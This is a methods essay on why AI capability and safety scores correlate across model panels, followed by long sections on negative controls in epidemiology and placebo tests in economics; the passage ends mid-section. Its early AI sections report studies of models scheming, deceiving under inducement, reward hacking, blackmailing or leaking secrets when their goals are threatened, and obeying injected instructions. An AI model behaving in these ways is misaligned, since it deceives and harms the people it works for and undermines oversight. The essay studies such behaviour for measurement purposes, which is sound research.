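# Negative controls and differential predictions for testing links between AI capability and safety

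## What could make capability and safety scores move together?

Negative controls and differential predictions are two ways to check whether a correlation means what people think it means. Epidemiologists and economists use them when they cannot run an experiment, and researchers who compare AI models often cannot run one either. These researchers give a set of models a test of general ability and a test of safety, see the scores rise or fall together, and infer that some risk grows or shrinks as models improve. But the models also differ in who built them, when, on what data, and with how much work on safety.

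A capability score is a single number that summarizes a model's general ability, usually calculated from several knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. A safety score is a model's result on a benchmark for a safety property, scaled so that higher means safer. The capability correlation is the correlation between these two scores across a set of models, called the model panel.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) reports a result close to the claim that more capable models misbehave more often. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that users or developers did not intend. On average, the more capable models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI schemed at higher rates, though results varied widely from task to task.

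A claim like this rests on a plot in which each point is one model. The plot below shows 18 models from 2024 and 2025, using data from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The vertical axis shows safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives a tool-using model harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task it completes. The horizontal axis shows provider-reported accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

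```
AgentHarm safety score (higher = safer)

0.9 |     M
    |
    |
0.8 |        x
    |                 x    M                             O
    |                      x
0.7 |
    |
    |                                           x
0.6 |                        x         x      O
    |
    |
0.5 |                                        O
    |                             O
    |                         O
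0.4 |                         M
    |   x
    |
0.3 |               O
    |
    |        x          x
0.2 +--------------------------------------------------------
          30        40        50        60        70        80
                     GPQA accuracy, per cent

     O = OpenAI     M = Meta     x = other developers
```

Safety scores hardly change with GPQA scores across the 18 models, whereas they would fall if more capable models misbehaved more. Among OpenAI's six models, safety rises with every increase in GPQA score, from GPT-4o-mini (40% on GPQA, safety 0.31) to o3-mini (77%, safety 0.77). The trend is reversed among Meta's three. Llama 3.1 8B has the best safety score of all 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA score, while Llama 3.3 70B, the most capable of the three, has a safety score of only 0.39. Testing only OpenAI's models would therefore suggest that agents get safer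 as they become more capable, while testing only Meta's would suggest the opposite.

Rank correlation puts a number on this. Order the models by capability, order them again by safety, and compare each model's two positions. Spearman's version, the usual one in this field, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. (Ties call for a small correction.) It runs from +1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. OpenAI's models have d = 0 throughout, so ρ = +1. Meta's have ranks 1, 2, 3 on capability and 3, 2, 1 on safety; the squared differences add up to 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. For all 18 models ρ comes to about +0.12, and without Meta's three it comes to about +0.37. Ranks throw away the size of the gaps between models, which is mostly a virtue here, because ten points on GPQA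 and ten points on AgentHarm have no common unit.

### Three claims from one kind of plot

People use plots like this to support three different claims, and the claims need different evidence.

One possible explanation is that the safety test measures capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued that this is probably true of a safety benchmark whose scores closely track capability, and that a developer could therefore present a bigger model as a safety advance. Their capability score is a weighted combination of twelve benchmarks (the first principal component). Across chat models, it had a correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers commonly treat as a measure of alignment with human preferences. The property a test is supposed to measure, such as honesty, is called its construct. A score, such as the percentage of true answers to a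 particular list of questions, can rise while the construct stays the same.

Another claim is that a risk grows with capability. Apollo Research's finding is one example. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied the *Safetywashing* paper, likewise says that the risk of models helping to make weapons increases with general capability. These are claims about the models, made on the assumption that the test fairly measures what it is meant to measure.

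*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, makes the opposite claim, that risk can shrink as capability grows. It argues that models have so far become more aligned as they became more capable, on several measures, including compliance with the written specification of their behaviour. It also argues that this improvement is not enough given the rising stakes, and it counts dishonesty and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing the task) among the unsolved problems.

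When safety scores rise with capability, the slope alone isn't enough to show whether the test is measuring capability or the risk is shrinking as models become more capable. High scores are evidence of safety only in the second case.

Capability can predict safety without causing it. Suppose newer models are safer only because developers spend more on safety every year. Capability will then keep predicting safety for as long as the spending continues, which may be enough for forecasting. But if capability itself makes models safer, the trend would continue even if the spending stopped. Most of the practical disagreement is over this causal claim, because it bears on whether safety work is needed at all.

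Most safety tests mix ability, which is what a model can do if it tries, with disposition, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Scheming well takes planning, so a model that never schemes may be unwilling to scheme or may be bad at it. Apollo Research thinks its own tests measure ability and disposition "in a way that is hard to disentangle". If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, Apollo is not confident that the first is better at scheming, because a difference in disposition could explain the whole gap.

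### Five rival explanations

Suppose that a panel does show a clear slope. At least five things could have put it there without the claim being true.

A **competence confound** occurs when a safety score changes because of a model's ability to do the test, with no change in its disposition. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of Llama 3.1 8B's high score may come from failed attempts. InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the data it reads, has a similar weakness. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable answer on only 116 of the 300 items that Wang and colleagues compared. It resists 12% of the time if unusable answers count as successful attacks, and 74% if they count as safe. More capable models also gave usable answers more often (ρ = +0.55), so this scoring choice affects the measured relationship between capability and safety.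 *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) similarly found that weaker models look less deceptive on very difficult questions because they fall back on guessing.

In these cases, incompetence makes weak models look safe, which favours the claim that risk grows with capability. Incompetence can also make weak models look unsafe. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and picks out the unsafe ones, which partly tests comprehension. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with the knowledge benchmark MMLU at +0.71. Scoring the same models on the same records by the share of harmless ones they correctly identified lowered the correlation to +0.16.

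**Developer and release date** are confounders, meaning shared causes that make two variables correlate even though neither affects the other. A newer model is usually more capable, and its developer has usually trained it differently for safety. In the simplest linear case, if release date correlates with capability at 0.8 and with safety at 0.6, and nothing else connects capability and safety, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

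*Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay from inside Anthropic, describes such a sequence. In the company's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared much more aligned than the Claude 4 models from four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5, two months later, did better still. The essay attributes much of the improvement to simple, targeted training interventions. A plot of safety against capability for these models would slope upward even if capability had not contributed to safety.

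Differences between developers at a fixed level of capability support the same conclusion. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models with and without inducements to deceive. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol had similar capability scores on long tasks, but under inducement GLM 5.3-Flash deceived in 94% of those tasks and GPT 5.6-Sol in 48%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (AISI, 2025) plotted GPQA scores against resistance to attacks and found that GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. This is plausible, but neither result proves it, because GPQA and similar tests may miss the kind of ability that matters for resisting an attack.

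**Method effect.** Two tests can correlate because they share a format or a scoring method. If both are multiple-choice, skill with multiple-choice questions raises both scores. If the same AI model grades both, a writing style that the grader favours also raises both. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) put 24 models through 904 scenarios with AI-based scoring and found a general alignment factor, meaning that models which did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. Alignment may really be that unified, but a shared format and style of grading could produce some of the same pattern. The scoring was checked against human judges, but this only partly addresses the problem, since people may favour the same style.

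Using graders from the same model family sometimes explains little of the correlation between two scores. After adjusting for knowledge scores, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and safety on a separate jailbreak test, which uses trick prompts to get a model to comply with forbidden requests. Both tests use graders from OpenAI's model family, which could have inflated the correlation. When the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Google model, the correlation fell only to +0.67.

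**Test items seen in training.** Benchmarks are public, and training data includes much of the public internet. A model that was trained on the questions may score well on both capability and safety tests, and a larger training set is likely to contain more questions from both. Training on material that closely resembles a test is a milder form of the same problem. For example, Anthropic made training data to address agentic misalignment, the tendency of a model acting on its own to blackmail people or leak secrets when its goals are threatened. *Alignment is not solved* reports that the rate of this behaviour dropped to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward. The training may have changed how the model behaves in general, or it may have only taught the model how to respond to one recognisable kind of scenario. Either would produce a near-zero score on that kind of scenario.

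**Chance in a small or selected panel.** Three models can be ranked in six orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation (+1 or −1), so Meta's −1 is almost no evidence of a link. OpenAI's +1 is harder to attribute to chance, since only one order in 720 produces it. But OpenAI's models are closely related, and whatever the company changed from one to the next may have moved both scores.

Correlations can be unreliable even on larger panels of models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between one R-Judge measure and AgentHarm safety on seven models, an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks also weakened, from −0.44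 on 21 models to −0.16 on 40, and it was +0.07 on the 19 added models alone. The change could be noise, since its 95% interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78.

The choice of scenarios can mislead in the same way. Anthropic cautions that its audit scenarios often contain details fitted to the models its researchers were working with at the time. Another model may fail less often partly because nobody had found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

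Ruling out one of these explanations tends to make another harder to rule out. Comparing only models from the same developer removes differences between developers, but it leaves very few models. When Wang and colleagues did this for blackmail and leaks, the correlation was +0.59 across eight OpenAI models, −0.90 across five from Qwen and −1.00 across four from Mistral. The correlations may differ because the companies train their models differently, or by chance because there are so few models.

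A negative control is a test for the same correlation where capability could not have produced it. Finding the correlation there suggests a rival explanation. A differential prediction is a result we would expect if capability produced the correlation but not if a rival explanation were true, so the outcome is evidence for one over the other.

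## How do epidemiologists use negative controls?

A biologist who suspects that a chemical kills cells will add a liquid containing it to one dish of cells and the same liquid without it to another. If the cells die in both dishes, something other than the chemical is killing them. The dish without the chemical is a negative control. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology with a 2010 paper. They applied the idea to studies in which researchers observe people but do not decide who gets a treatment.

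Influenza vaccination is the standard example. Many studies had found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during the flu season. Either the vaccine was very effective, or healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) compared these explanations by looking at the months outside the flu season. It covered 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, with 95% intervals.

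| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

In one study, vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people before flu season began, when there was too little flu for the vaccine to prevent many deaths. The gap was smaller during the season. The researchers concluded that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain the whole apparent benefit. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses made the apparent benefit larger before, during and after the season. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from this comparison whether the vaccine saved lives.

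*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a similar check for COVID-19 vaccines. These vaccines should not affect infections in the first ten days after injection, so a method that finds an effect in those days is biased.

Epidemiologists call the supposed cause the exposure. Death before the flu season is a **negative control outcome** because the exposure cannot affect it but the suspected bias can. A **negative control exposure** stands in for the supposed cause. It cannot affect the outcome but has the same suspected biases.

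A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, makes the logic easier to see. The disputed arrow runs from vaccination to death in flu season. Frailty has arrows to both, because frail people are less likely to get vaccinated and more likely to die. Frailty also has an arrow to death before flu season, but vaccination does not. The only path between vaccination and death before the season runs through frailty, so a correlation between them is a sign of confounding. In the diagram for a control exposure, the confounder has arrows to the exposure, the control exposure and the outcome, but the control exposure has no arrow to the outcome.

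### Tomorrow's air pollution

Flanders, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *A Method for Detection of Residual Confounding*, used tomorrow's air pollution as a control exposure. They were studying whether ozone sends people with asthma to emergency departments in Atlanta. Tomorrow's ozone cannot cause today's asthma attack. But a spell of weather that lasts several days could affect ozone on both days, and could affect asthma too. Their model was

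log(expected visits) = α + β × (earlier ozone) + φ × (next-day ozone) + measured covariates

If the model includes everything it should, φ is zero. The test flags a problem if the estimate of φ divided by its standard error is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

To test how well a negative control works, Flanders and colleagues simulated data in which ozone had no effect on asthma, then deliberately left covariates out of the analysis.

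| Left out of the analysis | Bias in the ozone estimate (log rate ratio) | Simulations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0006 | 5% |
| Day of the week | 0.0070 | 77% |
| Time trends | −0.0077 | 44% |
| Time trends and month | −0.0439 | 100% |
| Maximum temperature | 0.0112 | 14% |
| Minimum and maximum temperature | 0.0127 | 24% |

The alarm rate depends on more than the size of the bias. Leaving out both temperatures caused nearly twice as much bias as leaving out the day of the week, but set off the alarm less than a third as often. The test was even worse at detecting errors in the ozone measurements. In simulations where ozone had an effect, measurement error removed most of the estimated effect, but the alarm rate was only 7%, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance.

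### What the control reveals about the bias

A control can reveal a confounder only if the confounder affects the control too. Schuemie, in *Method Validity*, gives the last digit of a social security number as an example of a useless control. No drug can change it, but neither can anything that would bias a study of the drug. Lipsitch and his co-authors called this condition **U-comparability**, where U stands for the unmeasured causes. Ideally, the same unmeasured causes link the exposure to both the main outcome and the control outcome. If the control is an exposure, the same unmeasured causes ideally link both exposures to the outcome.

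A simple linear model shows why this matters. Let A be the exposure, Y the outcome, N a negative control outcome and U an unmeasured confounder:

Y = τA + γU + noise

N = δU + noise

Here τ is the true effect of the exposure, and γ and δ are the effects of the confounder on the two outcomes. Let λ be the average difference in U between people whose exposure differs by one unit. Then a regression on A alone gives

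slope for Y = τ + γλ

slope for N = δλ

The bias is γλ. If the slope for N is not zero, then λ is not zero, and the main estimate is biased as long as U affects Y. Subtracting the slope for N from the slope for Y gives τ + (γ − δ)λ, which equals the true effect τ only if U affects both outcomes equally. U-comparability does not guarantee this, because it requires the two outcomes to have the same confounders but not to be affected by them equally.

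In the earlier example, release date correlated with capability at 0.8 and with safety at 0.6, which alone gave capability and safety a correlation of 0.48. A control outcome that also correlates with release date at 0.6 would correlate with capability at 0.48, and subtracting this from the correlation between capability and safety would correctly leave zero. A control that correlates with release date at only 0.3 would correlate with capability at 0.24. This would still reveal the confounding, but subtracting it would leave 0.24, which would wrongly appear to be an effect of capability.

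The flu data have the same difficulty. Subtracting on the log scale means dividing one relative risk by the other. For deaths, dividing the in-season figure by the pre-season one gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, as if the vaccine raised the death rate by 44%. Dividing by the post-season figure gives 0.56/0.74 = 0.76, a 24% reduction. The bias evidently faded over the year, perhaps because many of the frailest unvaccinated people died early. If the bias during the season was halfway between its pre-season and post-season values (on the log scale), the corrected relative risk is 1.04 for deaths and 0.99 for pneumonia, or almost no effect. But we cannot tell from these data how fast the bias faded.

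With more than one confounder, a control can mislead even if it shares them all. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, work through a case with two. Suppose each confounder adds 1 to the bias in the main estimate, for a total of 2. If one adds 1 to the control's slope and the other subtracts 1, they cancel and the control shows no bias. If instead one adds 2 and the other adds nothing, subtracting the control's slope from the main estimate gives the right answer, even though the control shares only one confounder, because the total bias is the same in both.

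Subtraction also makes little sense when the outcomes have different units. Tchetgen Tchetgen's control outcome calibration approach avoids this by regressing the control outcome on both the exposure and the main outcome. Suppose Y contains no noise, so that Y − τA = γU. Then N = (δ/γ)(Y − τA) + noise, and the coefficients on A and Y are −τδ/γ and δ/γ. Dividing the first by the second and changing the sign gives τ, whatever the units of N. The approach relies on the strong assumption that what a person's outcome would have been without the exposure captures all the confounding between the exposure and the control. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that either ordinary measurement error in Y or differences between people in the effect of the exposure is enough to bias the result.

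For a control exposure, researchers usually put it in the same regression as the main exposure and compare the coefficients. Suppose the main exposure correlates with U at a, the control exposure correlates with U at c, and the two are related only through U. With all three variables scaled to a variance of 1, the coefficients are

main exposure: τ + γa(1 − c²)/(1 − a²c²)

control exposure: γc(1 − a²)/(1 − a²c²)

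For positive a and c, the bias terms match only when a = c. Simply including the control reduces the bias but does not remove it. The bias falls by 14% if a and c are both 0.4, and by 39% if both are 0.8. *A New Method for Partial Correction of Residual Confounding* (Flanders, 2015) likewise found that adding future air pollution to a model can remove some of the confounding.

Measurement error lowers c, and it can make a harmless exposure look harmful. Studies of smoking in pregnancy often use the father's smoking as a control, since it shares much of the family background but should not affect the womb in the same way. But researchers often get the father's data from the mother, who may remember his habits less accurately than her own. This error will weaken the association between his smoking and the child's health, and the difference between the parents' associations will look like an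 effect of the mother's smoking.

Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017), in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, simulated errors in measuring a control exposure, using yes-or-no exposures that had no effect on the outcome. Confounding alone gave the main exposure a false effect of 0.140. Subtracting the apparent effect of a perfectly measured control removed all of it. The remaining false effect was 0.046 when 10% of the control values were wrong, and the full 0.140 when half were wrong, because the control was then pure noise. They advise against using control exposures to correct the size of an effect, though they still think a large gap between exposure and control is useful evidence alongside other studies.

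### Using two controls together

A control outcome and a control exposure together can do what neither does alone, which is to estimate how differently the confounder affects Y and N. Call the control exposure Z. In the linear model there are two steps:

1. Regress N on A and Z, and save the predicted values of N.
2. Regress Y on A and those predicted values. The coefficient on A is τ.

This works because Z can help predict N only by carrying information about U. The predicted N is therefore δ times the predicted U, and the second regression becomes Y = τA + (γ/δ) × (predicted N) + noise. The regression estimates the ratio γ/δ, so we don't need to assume it equals 1. Statisticians call the function that converts the control outcome into the confounder's contribution to Y a confounding bridge. **Proximal causal inference** extends the idea beyond linear models and treats the controls as imperfect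 measurements, or proxies, of the confounders.

*Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) uses this design to study neutralising antibodies and COVID-19. The control exposure is the level of antibodies that bind to the virus's spike protein, which is assumed to affect the disease only through neutralisation. The control outcome is respiratory illness in people who test negative for the virus. Someone who meets a lot of people is more likely to catch either illness, so the control outcome partly reflects social contact. The control exposure is invalid if binding antibodies also protect people in some other way.

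The design also requires that Z carry information about U beyond what A provides, and that the controls be rich enough to represent the confounders. If all the variables are categorical, each control must have at least as many categories as U. Researchers can add controls to meet this condition, but each one must also be valid. In some of Penning de Vries and Groenwold's examples with violated assumptions, the corrected estimate was considerably more biased than the uncorrected one.

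Some epidemiologists suggest that a range of possible effects, based on weaker assumptions, may sometimes be better than a single corrected figure. *Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models* (2026) takes this approach to confounding between neighbourhoods. An analyst first sets a limit on the size of the bias. Since the direction of the bias is unknown, the range must extend equally far on both sides of the estimate. A control outcome can then indicate the direction and rule out part of the range, or show that the analyst's limit was too low.

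### Selection and measurement bias

In *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies*, Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues (2016) extended the use of negative controls beyond confounding to bias from how people enter a study and how researchers measure variables.

A study of cholera vaccine in rural Haiti found its cases at treatment centres, and vaccinated people might have been more or less likely to go there. To check for this selection bias, the investigators ran a parallel study of patients whose diarrhoea tested negative for cholera. Vaccination was associated with 58% protection against cholera (95% interval 13% to 80%) and had no association with the other diarrhoea. If vaccinated people had seemed protected only because they avoided the centres, the vaccine would have appeared to prevent both.

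Measurement bias can occur even in a randomised trial. In a trial of safe water storage and chlorination, parents in the treatment group reported 36% less diarrhoea in their children, perhaps partly to please the researchers. To check for this bias, the researchers had also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, which cleaner water should not prevent, and found no reduction in either. This is evidence against the bias if parents who wanted to please would have under-reported every illness. It is weaker evidence if they understood that the treatment was meant to prevent diarrhoea, because they could then have under-reported only that.

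Differences in recall can cause a similar problem. A study of childhood illness and multiple sclerosis also asked participants about broken arms, concussion and tonsillectomy, none of which should cause the disease. Two of the three had a statistically significant association with it. People with multiple sclerosis may have tried harder than other participants to remember past events, in which case their reports of childhood infections are suspect too.

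A negative control for detection bias has to be detected in the same way as the outcome being studied. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, require this in studies where patients or doctors know who got which treatment. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* suggests bone fractures as a control for acute pancreatitis after COVID-19 vaccination. Both conditions have severe symptoms, so crowded hospitals should delay their detection to a similar degree. Fractures would be a poor control for a mild illness that people often ignore. Similarly, if an AI grader favours a certain writing style, a control for that bias needs the same grader and answers that vary in that style as much as those in the main test.

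### Calibrating with many controls

Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), a network of researchers who analyse medical records, typically uses 50 to 100 negative controls instead of looking for one with the same confounding as the main estimate. Schuemie, who led the chapter on validity in the network's handbook, argues that the true pattern of confounding is unknowable and that a control with exactly the same pattern probably does not exist. OHDSI assumes that the biases of its many controls are a fair sample of the biases that could affect the main estimate.

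The method is **empirical calibration**. Each control is a pair of an exposure and an outcome with no causal link, so its true log relative risk is zero. Its estimate is a bias plus random error. Schuemie and his colleagues assume that the biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimate both from the controls. For a new estimate θ with standard error s, the usual test statistic is θ/s. The calibrated one is

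z = (θ − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

Suppose a study finds a relative risk of 1.5, which is 0.405 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.1. The usual statistic is 4.05, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.00003, so chance could hardly explain the result. If the controls have an average bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the calibrated statistic is 0.305/0.224 = 1.36, and the p-value rises to about 0.09. Ordinary bias could then explain the result fairly easily.

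Calibration can also bring results from different databases closer together. In a study of depression treatments, it raised the share of estimates with low heterogeneity between databases (an I² below 25%) from 58% to 83%. Part of this improvement may be arithmetic, because calibration usually widens uncertainty intervals, and wider intervals make disagreements look smaller.

Researchers can also use a large set of negative controls to test a statistical method before relying on it. *Simultaneously accounting for the winner's curse and sample structure in Mendelian randomization* (2026) evaluates methods that use genetic variants as stand-ins for exposures. It pairs each of 53 traits with four natural hair colours and skin tanning ability, giving 265 pairs with no expected causal effect. Two existing methods produced far too many small p-values, while the proposed method did not. Most of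 the excess disappeared among pairs with no significant sign of sample structure, such as shared ancestry or overlapping participants, which suggests that sample structure caused much of it. The 265 tests are not independent, partly because having one natural hair colour rules out the others.

The main objection to calibration is that using many controls does not help if they are unsuitable. Bots and colleagues report that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls do not represent the biases in the main estimate, and that calibration works best when the controls share that estimate's sources of bias. Calibration therefore reduces the U-comparability problem but does not remove it. It also makes real effects easier to miss.

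### Misleading passes and false alarms

A negative control that shows no association does not rule out bias in the main estimate. The study may be too small to detect the association, two biases may cancel out, or the control may miss an important confounder. The control may also understate the bias. If the confounder affects the main outcome five times as strongly as it affects the control, a control slope of 0.05, which could easily be mistaken for zero, implies a bias of 0.25. Penning de Vries and Groenwold therefore argue that researchers should decide what counts as a small association by calculating how much bias it would imply in the main estimate.

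Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that hide a real effect, such as recording exposures wrongly. Positive controls, where the true effect is known and not zero, detect these errors better. Because good positive controls are rare, OHDSI makes its own by adding simulated cases to the data for a negative control. For example, doubling the number of cases among exposed people creates a true relative risk of 2, and the researchers can check whether their analysis recovers it.

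False alarms occur when the exposure affects the control. In the linear model, an effect of size κ makes the control's slope κ + δλ. The control then shows an association even without confounding, and subtraction wrongly removes κ from the estimate. Such effects can be indirect. A drug that raises blood pressure may cause heart disease years later, which rules out heart disease as a control outcome. Tomorrow's ozone would stop being a valid control if a rise in asthma visits led officials to restrict traffic.

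A false alarm can also come from a confounder that affects the control but not the main estimate. Flanders and colleagues describe an unmeasured factor that influences both asthma and the next day's weather. Tomorrow's ozone would then correlate with today's asthma, even if the analysis had controlled for all confounding of today's ozone. Adding the next day's weather to the model fixes this, but it can also make the test much worse at detecting a faulty model. In their simulations without time trends, it lowered the chance that the test statistic was larger for the faulty model than for the correct one from 86% to 46%, which is no better than chance.

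Researchers therefore need an argument about causes to show that a control is informative. The data cannot settle that argument, and researchers seldom publish it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the biases of the main association. They recommend that researchers state in advance which bias they are looking for and what they will count as a null result. They also suggest ranking multiple controls beforehand by how well they are likely to meet the assumptions, because averaging controls that point in opposite directions can make a biased study look unbiased.

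## How do economists use falsification tests?

Economists also use negative controls, but usually call them **placebo tests** or falsification tests. A researcher repeats the main analysis with one part changed so that the true effect should be zero.

*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) illustrates the main forms of placebo test with Peisakhin and Rozenas's study of Ukraine's 2014 election. Precincts with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties. The news may have won those parties votes, or reception may have been better in places that already favoured Russia.

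One form of the test replaces the outcome with something fixed before the treatment. Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced votes with the share of Russian speakers in each precinct, which the broadcasts could not have changed. If signal quality had predicted that share, the signal would probably have been reaching places that were already sympathetic.

Another falsification test uses a false treatment date. The researcher keeps only the data from before a policy began, pretends it began earlier, and estimates its effect in the usual way. If the treated group seems to pull ahead after the false date, the groups were already diverging before the policy.

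Tests with false dates can also show that a study understates the role of chance. Achen and Bartels found that New Jersey's beach counties turned against Woodrow Wilson in 1916, after a series of shark attacks, and calculated a p-value of 0.01. Fowler and Hall repeated the comparison between coastal and inland counties for 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. They found a significant difference in 27% of them, although chance should produce one in only 5%. In 32% the difference was larger than New Jersey's, which suggests a p-value of 0.32. That estimate assumes that coastal and inland counties diverged about as often in Wilson's time as in the other years.

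A pseudo-treatment is what epidemiologists call a negative control exposure. Peisakhin and Rozenas used the signal for Russian sports television as one, and found that precincts with better sports reception did not vote more for pro-Russian parties. The regression should also include the real treatment, news reception, because something like hills could weaken both signals, and sports reception could then predict votes just because it predicts news reception. Peisakhin and Rozenas also checked people with satellite television, who did not depend on the broadcast signal, and again found no link between signal quality and support for Russia.

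A second control group is another check. To evaluate a job-training programme, a researcher could compare trainees with eligible people who chose not to join, or with people who were not eligible. The first group may be less motivated, and the second may have different job prospects. Once the researcher adjusts for known differences, the two untreated groups should have similar outcomes. If they do not, at least one is a poor comparison. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, recommend comparing the two groups directly instead of estimating the programme's effect once with each group, because the trainees' outcomes are irrelevant to whether the control groups have similar outcomes.

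### LaLonde's job-training data

The best-known placebo test in economics uses data from the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. The men in the programme were former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. The programme chose participants at random from a pool of candidates, so comparing trainees with the rest of the pool gives a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect.

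In 1986 Robert LaLonde tested whether economists could have reproduced the result of a randomised experiment without its control group. The experiment had shown that training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), and applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative.

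LaLonde also ran the analysis on earnings in 1975, before the training. The true effect was zero, but many of the estimates were again large, negative and statistically significant. An economist without the experimental results could therefore have seen that something was wrong with the estimates.

Later researchers mostly used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also known. The table shows the average difference in earnings between the 185 trainees in this subset and each comparison group, before any adjustment. The figures come from *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025).

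| Comparison group | Difference in 1978, after training | Difference in 1975, before training |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised controls | +$1,794 | about +$260 |
| CPS | −$8,497 | −$12,118 |
| PSID | −$15,204 | −$17,531 |

The men in the surveys had much better jobs than the trainees, and adjustment has to remove that difference. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba used newer methods that compare trainees only with similar men, and got close to the experimental result. Imbens and Xu confirmed that several modern methods get close to it with the CPS group. But when they used 1975 earnings as a placebo outcome, every method still gave a large negative estimate. Restricting the data to more comparable men did not fix this.

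The good result with the CPS group may therefore have been luck. With the PSID group, the modern estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the estimates were negative. Even with the CPS group, the methods predicted poorly who would benefit. Estimated effects for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the CPS data, so large errors in both directions had partly cancelled out in the average.

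However, a failed placebo test does not prove that the main estimate is wrong. Imbens and Xu had to stop adjusting for 1975 earnings in order to use them as an outcome. The main analysis does adjust for them, which may remove some of the bias that appeared in the test. The size of the placebo estimate also depends on the method. Athey and Imbens adjusted for 1974 earnings and other characteristics in a different way, and got a placebo estimate of −$900 with a standard error of $330. Their adjustment removed over 90% of the original gap, but the remaining gap was still half the size of the training effect.

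Placebo tests are also limited as a way to choose between methods. In 1989, Heckman and Hotz proposed using specification tests, which check a model's assumptions, to discard the worst models. But several models could pass and still give different answers, and the tests could not show which was right.

### Tests of instrumental variables

An instrument is a variable that changes how much of a treatment people receive, has no other effect on the outcome, and is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Researchers use it to isolate variation in the treatment that is free of confounding.

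For example, Martin and Yurukoglu used Fox News's position in the cable line-up to study whether watching the channel makes people vote Republican. Channels with lower numbers get more viewers. But cable companies might have given Fox News a lower number in conservative areas, so the researchers checked whether its position predicted the Republican vote in 1996, well before the 2008 vote they were studying. They found no sign that it did.

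*Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 highly cited papers that used instruments, published in five leading economics journals between 2013 and 2023. Of these papers, 51% included falsification tests. Among the papers with tests, 75% checked whether the instrument predicted something it should not, such as an earlier outcome, 24% checked whether the outcome was related to a pseudo-instrument, and 21% used other kinds of test. Some papers used more than one kind.

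Most tests with pseudo-instruments left out the real instrument, which can make a valid design fail the test. Nunn and Qian used US wheat production as an instrument for food aid to study how aid affects conflict. Grapes are not used as food aid, but weather affects both crops, so grape production can predict conflict through its correlation with wheat production. Grape production significantly predicted conflict when Danieli and colleagues left wheat out of the regression (p = 0.007), but not when they included it (p = 0.123).

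The number of controls matters too. More than a third of the papers with falsification tests used only one control. Danieli and colleagues used a larger set of controls to reanalyse two well-known studies.

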